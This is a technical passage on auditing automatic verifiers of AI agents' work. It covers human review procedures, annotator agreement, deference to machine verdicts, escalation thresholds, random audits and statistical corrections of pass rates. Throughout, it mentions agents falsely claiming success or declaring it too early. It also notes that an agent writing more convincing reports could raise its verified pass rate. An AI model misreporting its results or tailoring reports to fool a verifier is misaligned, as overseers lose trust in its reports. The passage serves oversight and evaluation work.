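The CAD study, in which agents' claims of success were far more reliable when they measured the part first, also tested its coded checks against an expert's judgement. Rodrigues and colleagues selected 81 valid parts: all 31 silent failures, all 25 wrong parts for which the agent had not claimed success, and 25 randomly chosen parts that had passed. A practising mechanical engineer judged each part against its specification without seeing the code's result. The engineer was a co-author but had written neither the specifications nor the checks.

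The engineer and the code agreed on 67 of the 81 parts (82.7%), and kappa was 0.64. Ten of the 14 disagreements were about the L-shaped bracket, which is specified as having a base of 60 × 40 mm and a wall 8 mm thick. The code required a depth of 40 mm, which is correct if the wall stands on the base. The engineer read the text as 48 mm, which is correct if the wall stands behind the base. Excluding the brackets, the two agreed on 58 of 62 parts (93.5%), and kappa rose to 0.87.

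Rodrigues and colleagues defend the code's reading because engineers normally measure the legs of such brackets to their outer edges, and the specification calls the other leg's measurement an "overall height". But if a practising engineer read the specification the other way, an agent could reasonably do so too. Adding "including the wall" to the specification would settle the question for every future bracket, whereas asking more reviewers would only have shown how many people prefer each reading.

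Outside the bracket task, the engineer accepted three of the 18 parts that the code had counted as silent failures. Because only one engineer reviewed the parts, we can't tell how many of these disagreements were the code's mistakes and how many were the engineer's. The agreement rate applies only to this sample, because the code had rejected 56 of the 81 parts, a much larger share than in the whole study.

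### MultiVerse: reviewing an LLM verifier's verdicts

Some MultiVerse tasks come with instructions on how to do the work, such as reading a spreadsheet back after changing it. Gemini 3.1 Pro judges three times from the record of the run whether the agent met each requirement, and the majority verdict counts. An attempt succeeds only if it passes this check and all the others that apply.

Yang and colleagues reviewed 180 of these verdicts on single requirements, each from a different attempt. They drew ten passes and ten failures from each of nine kinds of instruction. They did the first review with a model's help and with the recorded verdicts hidden. One author then checked 17 disputed or uncertain cases by hand.

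The final assessments matched the verifier's verdicts in 169 cases (93.9%). All 90 passes remained passes, and 11 of the 90 failures became passes. Some of the rejected requirements applied only if the agent took a certain action, and it never did. Other checks required more than the instruction did. In the rest, the verifier had counted duplicated entries in the final response or activity it was supposed to ignore under the rules.

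Most of these corrections did not change the overall result, because the attempt still failed something else. Three attempts changed from failure to success, which would raise the success rate in this sample by 1.7 percentage points. Neither that figure nor the 93.9% estimates an error rate for the whole benchmark, because the sample deliberately contained equal numbers of passes and failures.

The paper reports a manual review for only 17 of the 180 cases. If the reviewing model and the verifier made the same mistake, neither would have flagged it, and no person would have checked the case. The person who reviewed those 17 cases was one of the benchmark's creators. This audit is good at finding faulty criteria but is weaker evidence of how far the verifier agrees with independent people.

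A separate audit used more people but showed them a language model's verdict and explanation for each check. Professional reviewers examined 200 attempts, a second reviewer who could see the first one's assessment went over each case, and a third examined every supposed verifier error. Their final labels agreed with the majority verdicts on 97.5% of the database checks, 92% of the final-answer checks and all 100 instruction checks. Correcting the errors turned six successes into failures and two failures into successes, so the success rate fell from 44% to 42%.

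The perfect score on instructions may be partly due to reviewers seeing the verdicts. In the review with hidden verdicts, corrections overturned the complete instruction verdict in five of the 90 attempts with a recorded failure. At that rate, two or three of the 47 attempts that failed the instruction check in the second audit would have been reversed, but none were. The two samples differ and the numbers are small, so this could easily be chance, but it could also be because some reviewers went along with the verdicts they saw.

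### A procedure for human review

These cases suggest a procedure that a team could follow for any set of ambiguous runs:

1. **Write the criteria first.** They should say what counts as success when a website blocks the agent, which deviations are acceptable, and how to treat missing evidence. They should not demand anything that the task doesn't imply.
2. **Practise.** Reviewers judge a few runs with known labels and discuss their mistakes.
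3. **Hide the automatic verdict.** Reviewers get the task, the record of the run and the end state. They may read the agent's completion claim but can't use it as evidence.
4. **Collect two independent labels.** Besides "success" and "failure", reviewers can choose "undetermined" or "faulty task".
5. **Adjudicate.** A third person reads both sets of reasons and decides the cases on which the first two disagree.
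6. **Record the reasons.** The record names the evidence behind the verdict and, for a failure, whether the agent, the task or the tools caused it.

The first step prevents many later disagreements. Rosset and colleagues give the example of an agent asked where the NeurIPS 2025 conference takes place. Reasonable users could disagree on whether the answer may leave out the second venue in Mexico City. Rosset and colleagues judge such cases by the user's main purpose. An agent that books a restaurant table through OpenTable instead of Resy therefore succeeds, unless the user insisted on Resy. Others might prefer a stricter rule, but reviewers will disagree less often if they share a rule.

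Reviewers' reasons matter because two reviewers can reach the same verdict on different grounds, or different verdicts because they read the task differently. Counting votes would not have revealed that the disputes over ten CAD parts had a single cause. MultiVerse's task reviewers also had to write down what caused each failure, and they compared several attempts at the same task to separate agents' mistakes from defects in the task. The reviewers came from a different company from the people who wrote and corrected the tasks, so no reviewer judged work they would have to fix.

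None of the audits followed the whole procedure.

| Review | Automatic verdict hidden | Human labels | Handling of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodrigues and colleagues, 81 CAD parts | Yes | One engineer | Reported, not adjudicated |
| Yang and colleagues, 180 instruction verdicts | Yes | Model-assisted review | One author decided |
| Yang and colleagues, 200 attempts | No | Two reviewers, the second seeing the first's assessment | Discussion, with a third reviewer for supposed errors |
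| Rosset and colleagues, 106 web runs, first stage | Yes | At least two annotators | Majority, with a third annotator breaking ties |

### How far people agree

Two annotators labelled each of 103 web runs without seeing the verifier's output, after practising on ten runs with known labels. They agreed on the outcome in 79.6% of cases (kappa 0.57), which leaves about 21 runs for someone else to decide. They agreed less often, in 72.8% of cases (kappa 0.45), on whether the agent had carried out the work properly, regardless of the outcome. This suggests that judging the quality of an agent's work leaves more room for opinion than judging its result.

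People can also agree on a label and still be wrong. Rosset and colleagues had an expert re-examine 30 runs that annotators had labelled successful for AgentRewardBench, the earlier benchmark for judges of web agents. The expert considered eight of them failures. In one, the agent had to find the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot. The annotators seem to have overlooked that mistake, but some of the other seven disagreements may reflect the expert's stricter criteria. Only one expert checked the runs, so the new labels are not necessarily better than the old ones in every case.

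A single human label is therefore a poor standard for measuring a verifier.

### Correction or deference?

Showing reviewers the machine's reasons could help them find what they missed, or it could just persuade them. In the second stage of the web study by Rosset and colleagues, the same annotators saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and scores and said whether they agreed. They changed 34 outcome labels, or 16.6%. They changed 31 from success to failure and two from failure to success, all in agreement with the verifier. The one remaining change went against it. Agreement between the verifier and the annotators' combined labels rose from a kappa of 0.39 to 0.63.

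There is good evidence that some of these changes were corrections. One annotator wrote, "I initially gave too much credit for workflows that looked mostly correct". In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters and sorted the results by price, and the annotator trusted the outcome. The verifier pointed out a cheaper car visible in the filtered list. Anyone can confirm an error like that from the screenshots, even if the verifier noticed it first.

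The changes are also consistent with annotators deferring to the verifier, since 33 of the 34 changed labels moved towards its verdict, even though it is known to reject many real successes. Annotators had to say whether they agreed with a finished verdict, which is easier than judging the run again from the start. No comparison group reviewed the runs again without the verifier's output, so it is unclear how many mistakes people would have found by themselves. Annotators also never saw deliberately wrong verdicts with plausible reasons, which would have tested deference most directly.

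The annotators' agreement with each other is inconclusive. Raw agreement rose from 79.6% to 82.5%, which Rosset and colleagues describe as a slight improvement, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell from 0.57 to 0.53. With fewer runs labelled as successes, two annotators would agree more often by chance, and the published figures imply that this chance agreement rose from about 53% to 63%. The annotators did not simply adopt the verifier's labels, since their combined labels still differed from the verifier's on about one run in ten after the second stage.

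Both things probably happened. A team can keep most of the benefit by storing the first label before it shows anyone the machine's reasons. Reviewers may then change their label only if they can point to specific evidence in the run. The revised labels are likely to be better for deciding individual cases, but only the first labels are suitable for measuring how good the verifier is.

### What reviewers look at

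Reviewers' judgements also depend on how the software presents a run. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, asked 20 regular users of AI agents to judge completed office tasks. In some sessions, a chat window showed them the agent's progress list and results. In others, they could also open a diagram of the agent's steps and inspect each step's inputs and outputs. Every run contained an error. The table shows how many sessions ended in a correct judgement.

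| Task and error | Chat only | Chat and workflow diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Screening CVs: the agent treats a fictional place as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sorting news: the prompt swaps the destinations of two groups of articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Listing books: the prompt leaves out one of three required lists | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Updating customer reviews: the agent adds old reviews again | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
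| Total | 7 of 23 (30%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

The diagram helped most with errors that changed its shape. For example, a missing list appeared as a missing branch. The diagram helped less with the CVs, where the reviewer had to question one detail in a document.

Reviewers who looked only at the results were right in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared sources, such as the prompt and the finished spreadsheet, were right in 17 of 23. One participant approved the CV screening because there were three CVs and the final sheet had three rows, one of them marked as a fit. Another skipped the final sheet because it was long. Agents declare success too early based on the same superficial signals. This comparison of checking habits is weaker evidence than the comparison of interfaces, because participants chose how to check, and the more careful ones may have done better anyway.

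The experiment measured only how often people noticed errors. No run was correct, so someone who rejected everything would have got a perfect score. The diagram may also have made people more suspicious of good work. The participants were not trained reviewers and had no written criteria. Still, the result supports giving reviewers the steps and source documents along with the output, and asking reviewers to compare them.

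### High stakes and clear verdicts

Some runs deserve a human check even when the automatic verdict looks certain. (How to set confidence thresholds and divide a review budget is the subject of the next section.) The expected benefit of checking one passed run is

benefit = p × q × L

where p is the chance that the passed result is wrong, q is the chance that the reviewer notices, and L is the loss that this prevents. Suppose 2% of a verifier's passes are wrong and reviewers notice 65% of errors. For a $5,000 payment, the expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.65 × 5,000 = $65, so a review that costs $20 is worth doing. For a $50 refund the benefit is 65 cents. The same verifier with the same confidence can therefore be good enough for one task and not for the other.

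The loss is largest when nobody can undo the action, such as sending a document, deleting a record or paying a stranger. Reviewers have to check these actions before the agent takes them, so they judge a proposed action instead of a finished run.

An agent can also reach the correct end state in a dangerous way. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to refund a duplicate charge. The agent may refund the right charge and the right amount without having checked that the charge was a duplicate, perhaps because it looked up a different one. An agent that works this way will eventually refund a valid charge.

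Lin and colleagues built test cases in which code checks whether the agent had obtained the necessary evidence before each action. On cases that required a single action, the best of ten combinations of model and agent software met all the conditions 61% of the time. Code could check this because someone had listed the required evidence for every case. Ordinary work often has no such list, so a person reviewing a large refund should check both the payment record and what the agent knew when it made the payment.

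## Choosing which runs to send to a person

Reviewing a run is more useful when its verdict is more likely to be wrong, and that likelihood varies between runs. To decide which runs to send to a person, a team needs a score that estimates how likely each verdict is to be right, a threshold for that score, and a way to divide a limited number of reviews.

### A score, a threshold and a budget

*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, sets out the basic rule. A second model estimates the probability s that a verdict is correct. The system trusts the verdict if s reaches a threshold, and otherwise sends the case to a person. The right threshold depends on the cost of a missed mistake and the cost of a review. If reviewers notice a share q of mistakes, each mistake causes a loss L and a review costs c, then a review is worthwhile when

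(1 − s) × q × L > c, which is the same as s < 1 − c / (q × L)

If a review costs $20 and catches 65% of mistakes, a $5,000 payment is worth reviewing unless the verdict is at least 99.4% likely to be right, while a $50 refund is worth reviewing only if that probability is below 38%.

This calculation works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that verdicts with a score of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. Cruder scores can be enough when the number of reviews is fixed. A team that can check 100 of 1,000 runs ranks them by the expected benefit of review and starts at the top. If all mistakes are equally serious, only the order of the scores matters.

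*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) recommends that the ranking also consider whether a reviewer could fix the error. In its test, when 20% of cases could be reviewed, this ranking left users exposed to about as many wrong answers as ranking by the chance of error alone. It did better only on a measure that depends on assumptions about which types of error people can fix.

### Four sources for the score

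The easiest score to obtain is the verifier's own stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters output near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested a larger model, GPT-4-turbo, on choosing the better of two chatbot replies. The model's stated confidence separated the choices that people agreed with from the others with an AUROC of only 0.55. Using the probability that the model assigned to its choice raised this to 0.64. The best method, with an AUROC of 0.72, was to prompt the model five times with example judgements from five different annotators and average the probabilities.

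The stated numbers from newer models are more useful, at least for agents' runs. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared several scores on web runs from AgentRewardBench and customer-service runs from τ²-bench. The table gives the AUROC for separating successful runs from failed ones.

| Judge | Score | 200 web runs | 1,280 customer-service runs |
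|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | Stated probability, after reasoning | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Stated probability, after reasoning | 0.905 | 0.847 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Share of ten votes | 0.686 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Stated probability, after reasoning | 0.753 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Share of five votes | 0.680 | – |
| Small trained judge | Probability of the verdict "success" | 0.922 | 0.903 |

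Gan and colleagues tested both agreement among repeated judgments and stated probability on two models, and agreement was the worse score for both. Five or ten votes can produce only a few different agreement scores, and a model may repeat the same mistake every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed trials in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level multiple-choice questions 50 times each. In 77% of the trials, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and in 48% of those the majority answer was wrong. These were exam questions and an older model, so the rate won't carry over to verdicts on runs, but it shows that a model can give consistent answers that are often wrong. *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses a tougher test of confidence that also challenges the judge's verdict, once and then repeatedly, to see whether it changes.

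Disagreement between a coded check and an LLM verifier can flag runs for human review, and it requires no extra checks if both already run. In MultiVerse, the two disagreed on about 8% of attempts. When both check the same requirement, one of them must be wrong, so reviewing these cases wastes little time. However, disagreement doesn't rank the flagged runs, and it misses every run on which both make the same mistake.

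Such shared mistakes are common among language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 84 cases in which a cheaper type of judge, called a decision model, was confidently wrong. Three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts (96%), when about 50% would be expected if the errors were independent.

The fourth option is a detector trained on labelled runs. Training the small judge in the table, which has 4 billion parameters, on 2,600 labelled customer-service runs raised its AUROC on such runs from 0.798 to 0.899, and a second round of training raised it to 0.903. The trained judge had a higher AUROC on those runs than either of the larger models. However, few teams have thousands of labelled runs.

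### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Jung and colleagues developed a way to choose the threshold so that the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below a limit. They used it for judges that compare two texts. For agents' runs, the procedure would be:

1. Set aside runs that people have labelled and that played no part in building the verifier.
2. Choose a limit for the error rate among accepted verdicts, such as 10%, and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, such as 5%.
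3. Let the verifier judge each run, and record its verdict and score.
4. Start with a strict threshold, and count how many verdicts it accepts and how many of those are wrong.
5. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. If the bound is within the limit, lower the threshold slightly and count again. Keep the last threshold that passes.
6. On new runs, accept verdicts whose score reaches the threshold and escalate the rest.

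The upper bound allows for chance in the labelled sample. Suppose the limit is 10% and a threshold accepts 200 verdicts, 12 of which are wrong. The observed error rate is 6%. If the true rate were above about 9.5%, 12 or fewer wrong verdicts would occur less than 5% of the time, so the upper bound is about 9.5% and the threshold passes. With 3 wrong verdicts out of 50, the observed rate is also 6%, but the upper bound is 14.8% and the threshold fails. Even if none of the accepted verdicts are wrong, there must be at least 29 of them for the threshold to pass.

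Jung and colleagues tested the method on comparisons of summaries, using 500 labelled cases. They set a target of 90% agreement with people and allowed a 10% chance of missing it. The accepted verdicts met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data and covered 55.7% of the cases. A single GPT-4-turbo judge, with a threshold based on the observed error rate rather than an upper bound on it, covered about as many cases (57.7%) but met the target in only 47.5% of the splits.

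The system sent uncertain cases to a stronger model and left a case undecided only if the strongest model was also unsure. On a set of chatbot conversations, people disagreed more often about the undecided cases than about the others, so a single reviewer may not be enough to settle them.

### Seeking more evidence before asking a person

A verifier is sometimes uncertain only because it lacks a fact that it could look up. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, therefore use two thresholds for judging answers to factual questions. The judge first decides from what it has learned in training. If it is too uncertain, the system searches the web and the judge decides again with the results. If it is still too uncertain by the second threshold, it abstains and marks the case for human review. (The study did not carry out the reviews.)

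With a 20% limit on errors, the search raised the share of cases that one judge decided from 7% to 82% on the harder set of questions. On the easier set, another judge's share rose from 87% to 100%. With a 5% limit, the judges decided almost none of the harder questions, even with the search. In 14% to 29% of cases, the judge was less certain after the search for more evidence than before it.

The average error rates stayed within the limits, but the guarantee strictly covers only thresholds fixed in advance. In the main experiments, Badshah and colleagues searched many pairs of thresholds on the same labelled cases, which can make the chosen pair look better than it is. They also report a stricter version that corrects for the search. A language model supplied the labels by comparing each answer with a reference, so the limits apply to disagreement with that model, not with people.

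For the airline refund, the second stage would query the payment record, which would probably settle most uncertain cases before anyone had to read a transcript.

### New runs have to resemble the labelled ones

Both methods assume that the labelled cases and the new ones come from the same source and are independent. A new agent, verifier or type of task breaks this assumption, so the team has to label new cases and choose the threshold again. The methods may still work after small changes. Jung and colleagues' method still met its target more than 90% of the time when the labelled cases and the new ones came from different chatbots. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later, and the error rates stayed within the limits even though fewer than half of the pages were the same.

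Changes between agents can be larger. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of AgentRewardBench in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among short runs but only 18% to 48% among long ones. Length may not be the cause, but a threshold chosen for an agent that takes few steps could fail badly for one that takes many.

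Agents' runs are also rarely independent, because developers usually make many attempts at the same tasks. Gan and colleagues examined 512 attempts at 32 simple browser tasks. With a 20% limit on errors, the usual calculation allowed their judge to reject 98% of these runs automatically. When they redrew the set of tasks at random, the error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5% of the draws, although the calculation is meant to keep that figure to 5%. Their own method resamples whole tasks to calculate the upper bound on the error rate, so that repeated attempts at one task do not count as independent evidence.

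A limit on the error rate can also be too easy to meet. Of the 512 attempts, 16% had succeeded, so a judge that rejected every run without reading it would have been wrong 16% of the time, within the 20% limit. A team should compare any guaranteed error rate with the rate it would get by giving every run the same verdict.

With whole tasks resampled and a 10% limit, the small trained judge could automatically reject 59% of the web runs and 30% of the customer-service runs. GPT-5.6-sol could reject 70% of the web runs but none of the customer-service runs. Gan and colleagues also looked for thresholds above which a judge could pass runs automatically, but these rarely met the limit. The method therefore mostly saves people from reading clear failures. Runs that look successful, including false successes, still need another check. The method will probably save less reading as agents improve,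 because there will be fewer failures to reject.

### Testing a run while it is still going

Long runs cost money, so a developer may want to stop a failing one early. But checking after every step makes false alarms more likely. If a test wrongly flags 5% of good runs at each of 20 steps, and these errors are independent, it will flag about 64% of good runs at least once.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, address this with a sequential test, which stays valid however many times the developer looks. A verifier scores the run after each step, and the test compares how well two explanations fit the scores so far:

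M = probability of these scores if the run fails / probability of these scores if it succeeds

A large M is evidence that the run will fail. Nobody knows these two probabilities exactly, so a simple classifier, trained on labelled runs, estimates the chance g that a run with these scores will succeed. Bayes' rule then gives

M = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π)

where π is the agent's overall success rate. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time and g is 0.2 for the current run, M is 4 × 1.5 = 6. The scores are then six times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one.

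The method sets the threshold using a separate set of labelled runs. It records the highest M in each successful run, then chooses a threshold that, with high confidence, no more than a chosen share of successful runs would ever exceed. Because it uses the highest value, the limit on that share applies to whole runs, whatever their length.

On one set of questions with a limit of 40%, the test flagged 78% of the failing runs and 31% of the successful ones. Using the verifier's raw score instead flagged 84% of the failing runs but also 60% of the successful ones. On mathematics problems, stopping the flagged runs saved 16% of the tokens and reduced accuracy from 57% to 49%. The other methods that Sadhuka and colleagues tried saved less than 2% of the tokens for similar accuracy. Many users would still rather pay for the extra tokens than accept the lower accuracy.

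The limit applies to the share of successful runs that the test flags, not to the share of flags that are wrong. Suppose an agent succeeds in 900 of 1,000 runs, and the test flags 90 of those successes (10%) and 50 of the 100 failures. Then 90 of the 140 flags are false alarms. When an agent succeeds this often, a flag is a reason to review the run rather than discard it.

### Finding false successes on a fixed budget

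Advani tested how many false successes people would see if they reviewed only the runs ranked most suspicious. A simple text classifier produced one ranking from the words and word pairs in the agent's closing message. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best LLM judge in the study, produced the other from transcripts with that message removed. The table shows the share of false successes each ranking found and how many of its flags were correct.

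| Runs flagged | Found by classifier | Classifier's precision | Found by judge | Judge's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

With 10% of runs flagged, the classifier found 72% of the false successes at 50% precision, and the judge found 13% at 58% precision. These figures cannot come from sets of runs with the same share of false successes. That share equals the flag rate times the precision, divided by the fraction of false successes found. For the classifier this gives 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or 7%, which matches the full data of 616 false successes and 8,146 true ones. For the judge it gives 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13, or 45%, which is close to the balanced sample that Advani used to test judges.

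In a set where nearly half the runs are false successes, a judge that flags 10% of the runs can find at most about a fifth of the false successes. The judge still does poorly after correcting for this. With the same ability to distinguish false successes, it would find roughly 15% of them in the full data, and only about one in ten of its flags would be right. This estimate is rough because the judge flagged only about 20 runs at this rate. Still, the classifier appears to be far ahead on both the share of false successes found and precision, although the published figures put it slightly behind on precision.

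The classifier's figures may be too high for new tasks, because they are more consistent with the AUROC of 0.94 it reached when training and test runs could share tasks than with the 0.83 it reached on unseen tasks. The classifier takes about a millisecond to score a run, compared with four seconds for the judge, so a company could easily score every run. The two methods miss somewhat different cases, and combining them raised the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.855.

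The classifier relies on wording, and both wording and tool names differ between an airline and a shop, so it needs labels from each new domain. When Advani trained it on one of these domains and tested it on the other, the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.70, depending on the type of classifier. Adding 50 labelled runs of each class from the new domain raised the AUROC of a linear version to 0.79, and adding 100 of each raised it to 0.83. The tree-based version used in the triage experiment got worse with the same additions, probably because it fitted the few new examples too closely.

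If false successes make up 7% of the runs, reviewers have to check about 700 randomly chosen runs to find even 50 examples. The labels also need renewing from time to time, because wording changes as companies adopt new models. A classifier trained on runs from 2024 reached an AUROC of only 0.73 on the newer benchmark.

### Why some audits have to be random

If people review only the runs with poor scores, they never see the bad runs that the verifier scored highly. Suppose a verifier accepts 800 of 1,000 runs each week, 40 of them wrongly, and people review the other 200. An update to the agent then raises the number of wrong acceptances to 120. The guarantee no longer applies because the runs have changed, but the reviewers still get about 200 runs and may not notice the increase. If they also checked 100 of the accepted runs at random, they could expect to find about 15 mistakes a week,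 up from 5 before the update.

A second LLM judge is a poor substitute for these audits, since different judges often make the same high-confidence mistakes. The audits also have to include rejected runs to find correct work that the verifier wrongly rejected. The Universal Verifier, for example, rejected about a third of the real successes on web tasks.

Ameur and colleagues recommend giving every run a known chance of review that never falls below a fixed minimum. Above that minimum, the chance should rise with the uncertainty of the verdict, in proportion to √(m(1 − m)), where m is the estimated probability that the run succeeded. A run with m = 0.5 is then about 2.3 times as likely to be reviewed as one with m = 0.95. Because the chances are known, the team can weight the results to estimate the overall success rate. Varying the chance is optional, because in their simulation, giving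 every run the same chance made the variance of that estimate only about 8% larger than the ideal allocation did.

Reviewers find fewer mistakes in randomly chosen runs than in runs flagged by a good detector. On Advani's figures, 1,000 runs would contain about 70 false successes. Reviewers would find about 50 of them in the 100 runs the classifier rated most suspicious, but about seven in 100 runs chosen at random. If a team moved 20 of its 100 weekly reviews to random audits, it would miss roughly five more false successes a week. But after a year it would have about 1,000 randomly chosen labels, which it could use to reset its thresholds and retrain its detector. Labels from escalated runs can't replace these, because they cover only runs the verifier was unsure about. The audited runs should go into the same queue as the escalated ones, unmarked, so that reviewers don't treat them as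 routine.

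## Calculating a success rate from imperfect verdicts

A team that knows how often its verifier wrongly passes and wrongly rejects results can correct the pass rate for both kinds of mistake. It can estimate these error rates by having people label a random sample of results, but a small sample gives only rough estimates, and some corrections add so much uncertainty that they aren't worth making.

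### How verdicts distort the rate

Let t be the share of results that are correct, q1 the verifier's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. The verifier passes a share q1 of the correct results and a share 1 − q0 of the wrong ones, so the expected pass rate is

p = q1·t + (1 − q0)(1 − t)

Suppose two agents each produce 900 outputs, and the same verifier, with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.8, checks both sets.

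| | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 540 (60%) | 180 (20%) |
| Correct outputs passed | 486 | 162 |
| Wrong outputs passed | 72 | 144 |
| All outputs passed | 558 (62%) | 306 (34%) |

The verifier overstates the stronger agent's success rate by 2 percentage points and the weaker agent's by 14, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 28. A verifier with fixed error rates multiplies every true difference in success rate by q1 + q0 − 1, which is 0.7 here. This factor, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that passes correct and wrong results equally often.

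A pass rate can also be too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that wrong passes and wrong rejections cancel when the success rate t equals (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1), which is two-thirds for this verifier. Above that rate, wrong rejections outnumber wrong passes, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time gets a pass rate of 83%.

Collecting more verdicts doesn't remove this bias. With 900 verdicts, the usual 95% interval around the weaker agent's pass rate runs from 31% to 37%, far from the true 20%. With 90,000 verdicts, the interval would be narrower but would still exclude 20%.

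### Solving for the true rate

Rearranging the equation gives

t = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The numerator subtracts the pass rate that the verifier would report if every result were wrong. Dividing by J then undoes the shrinkage. The formula gives (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.60 for the stronger agent and (0.34 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.20 for the weaker one.

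q1 and q0 are estimates from runs that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues point out that these runs may have a different success rate from the new ones, as long as the verifier's two error rates stay the same. If they do, a team could label one agent's runs and use the resulting error rates to correct the scores of many others.

### When the correction fails

Dividing by J magnifies every error in the inputs. An error of one point in the pass rate becomes 1.4 points when J is 0.7, and ten points when J is 0.1.

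Rosset and colleagues report two pass rates for Fara-7B on the WebVoyager tasks. Correcting them with the error rates they measured on two other sets of runs gives four different success rates, which shows how unstable a corrected rate can be.

| Verifier | Reported pass rate | Corrected with error rates from 140 runs | Corrected with error rates from 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's, with GPT-4o | 74.6% | 95% | 52% |
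| Universal Verifier | 37.9% | 55% | 49% |

WebVoyager's verifier has a J of about 0.3 on both sets, so moderate differences in its error rates change the calculated success rate by more than 40 points. The Universal Verifier's J is between 0.6 and 0.7, and its two calculated success rates are much closer together. None of the four success rates is a reliable estimate, because the error rates come from other tasks and the annotators of the 106 runs had seen the Universal Verifier's verdicts.

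The formula gives no answer when J = 0. A verifier that passes everything, like the release gate that passed all 220 café conversations, has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so the correction divides zero by zero. The formula can also give an impossible answer. If a verifier thought to pass 20% of wrong results passes only 15% of a new batch, the estimated success rate is −7%. If the batch is large, this suggests that the verifier's assumed error rates don't apply to it.

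The correction can also go wrong without warning if the verifier's error rates differ between agents. Suppose the weaker agent writes more convincing reports, so the verifier rejects only 70% of its wrong outputs instead of 80%. The agent's pass rate rises to 42%, and the correction, still calculated with 80%, gives a success rate of 31% instead of the true 20%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, and Mistral Large judged the answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones (J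 of 0.09) but did better on Qwen's (0.38). With separate error rates for each model, the interval included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each agent and reporting the difference with an interval. A large difference rules out using the same error rates for both agents, but a small one does not prove that doing so is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, and the two models were almost equally accurate. Yet correcting both with the same error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

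### Subtracting the average error

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids estimating the two error rates. People label a random sample of the agent's runs, and the team compares the verifier's pass rate on that sample with the true success rate. The difference is the verifier's average error, which the team subtracts from the pass rate on the remaining runs:

estimate = pass rate on unlabelled runs − (pass rate on labelled runs − success rate on labelled runs)

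Suppose people label 100 of the stronger agent's 900 outputs, and the sample happens to match the averages exactly. The verifier passes 54 of the 60 correct outputs and 8 of the 40 wrong ones. That makes 62 passes when only 60 outputs were correct, so its pass rate is 2 points too high. The verifier also passes 62% of the other 800 outputs, so the estimated success rate is 62 − 2 = 60%.

If the team draws the labelled runs at random, this estimate is correct on average however bad the verifier is. With a verifier that passes everything, the formula returns the success rate among the labelled runs. However, the average error is specific to each agent, so each agent needs its own labels. Subtracting the stronger agent's average error of 2 points from the weaker agent's pass rate would give 32% instead of 20%, even though the verifier's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both. The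 Rogan-Gladen correction can reuse one agent's labels for another if the verifier's error rates are stable.

The tuned version, known as PPI++, adjusts how much the verdicts count:

estimate = s + λ × (pass rate on unlabelled runs − pass rate on labelled runs)

Here s is the success rate on the labelled runs. With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and with λ = 1 it is the plain version. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the best λ for yes-or-no verdicts. This value is the success rate among passed runs minus the success rate among rejected runs, with the difference multiplied by the unlabelled share of all runs. For the stronger agent, it is (54/62 − 6/38) × 800/900, or about 0.63.

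Two unlucky samples show how the methods differ. In each, the verifier passes 62% of the 800 unlabelled outputs, the true success rate is 60%, and λ stays at 0.63.

| The 100 labelled outputs | Human labels alone | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 are correct instead of 60, with the usual error rates | 70% | 60% | 63% | 66% |
| 60 are correct, but the verifier passes 12 of the 40 wrong ones instead of 8 | 60% | 53% | 56% | 57% |

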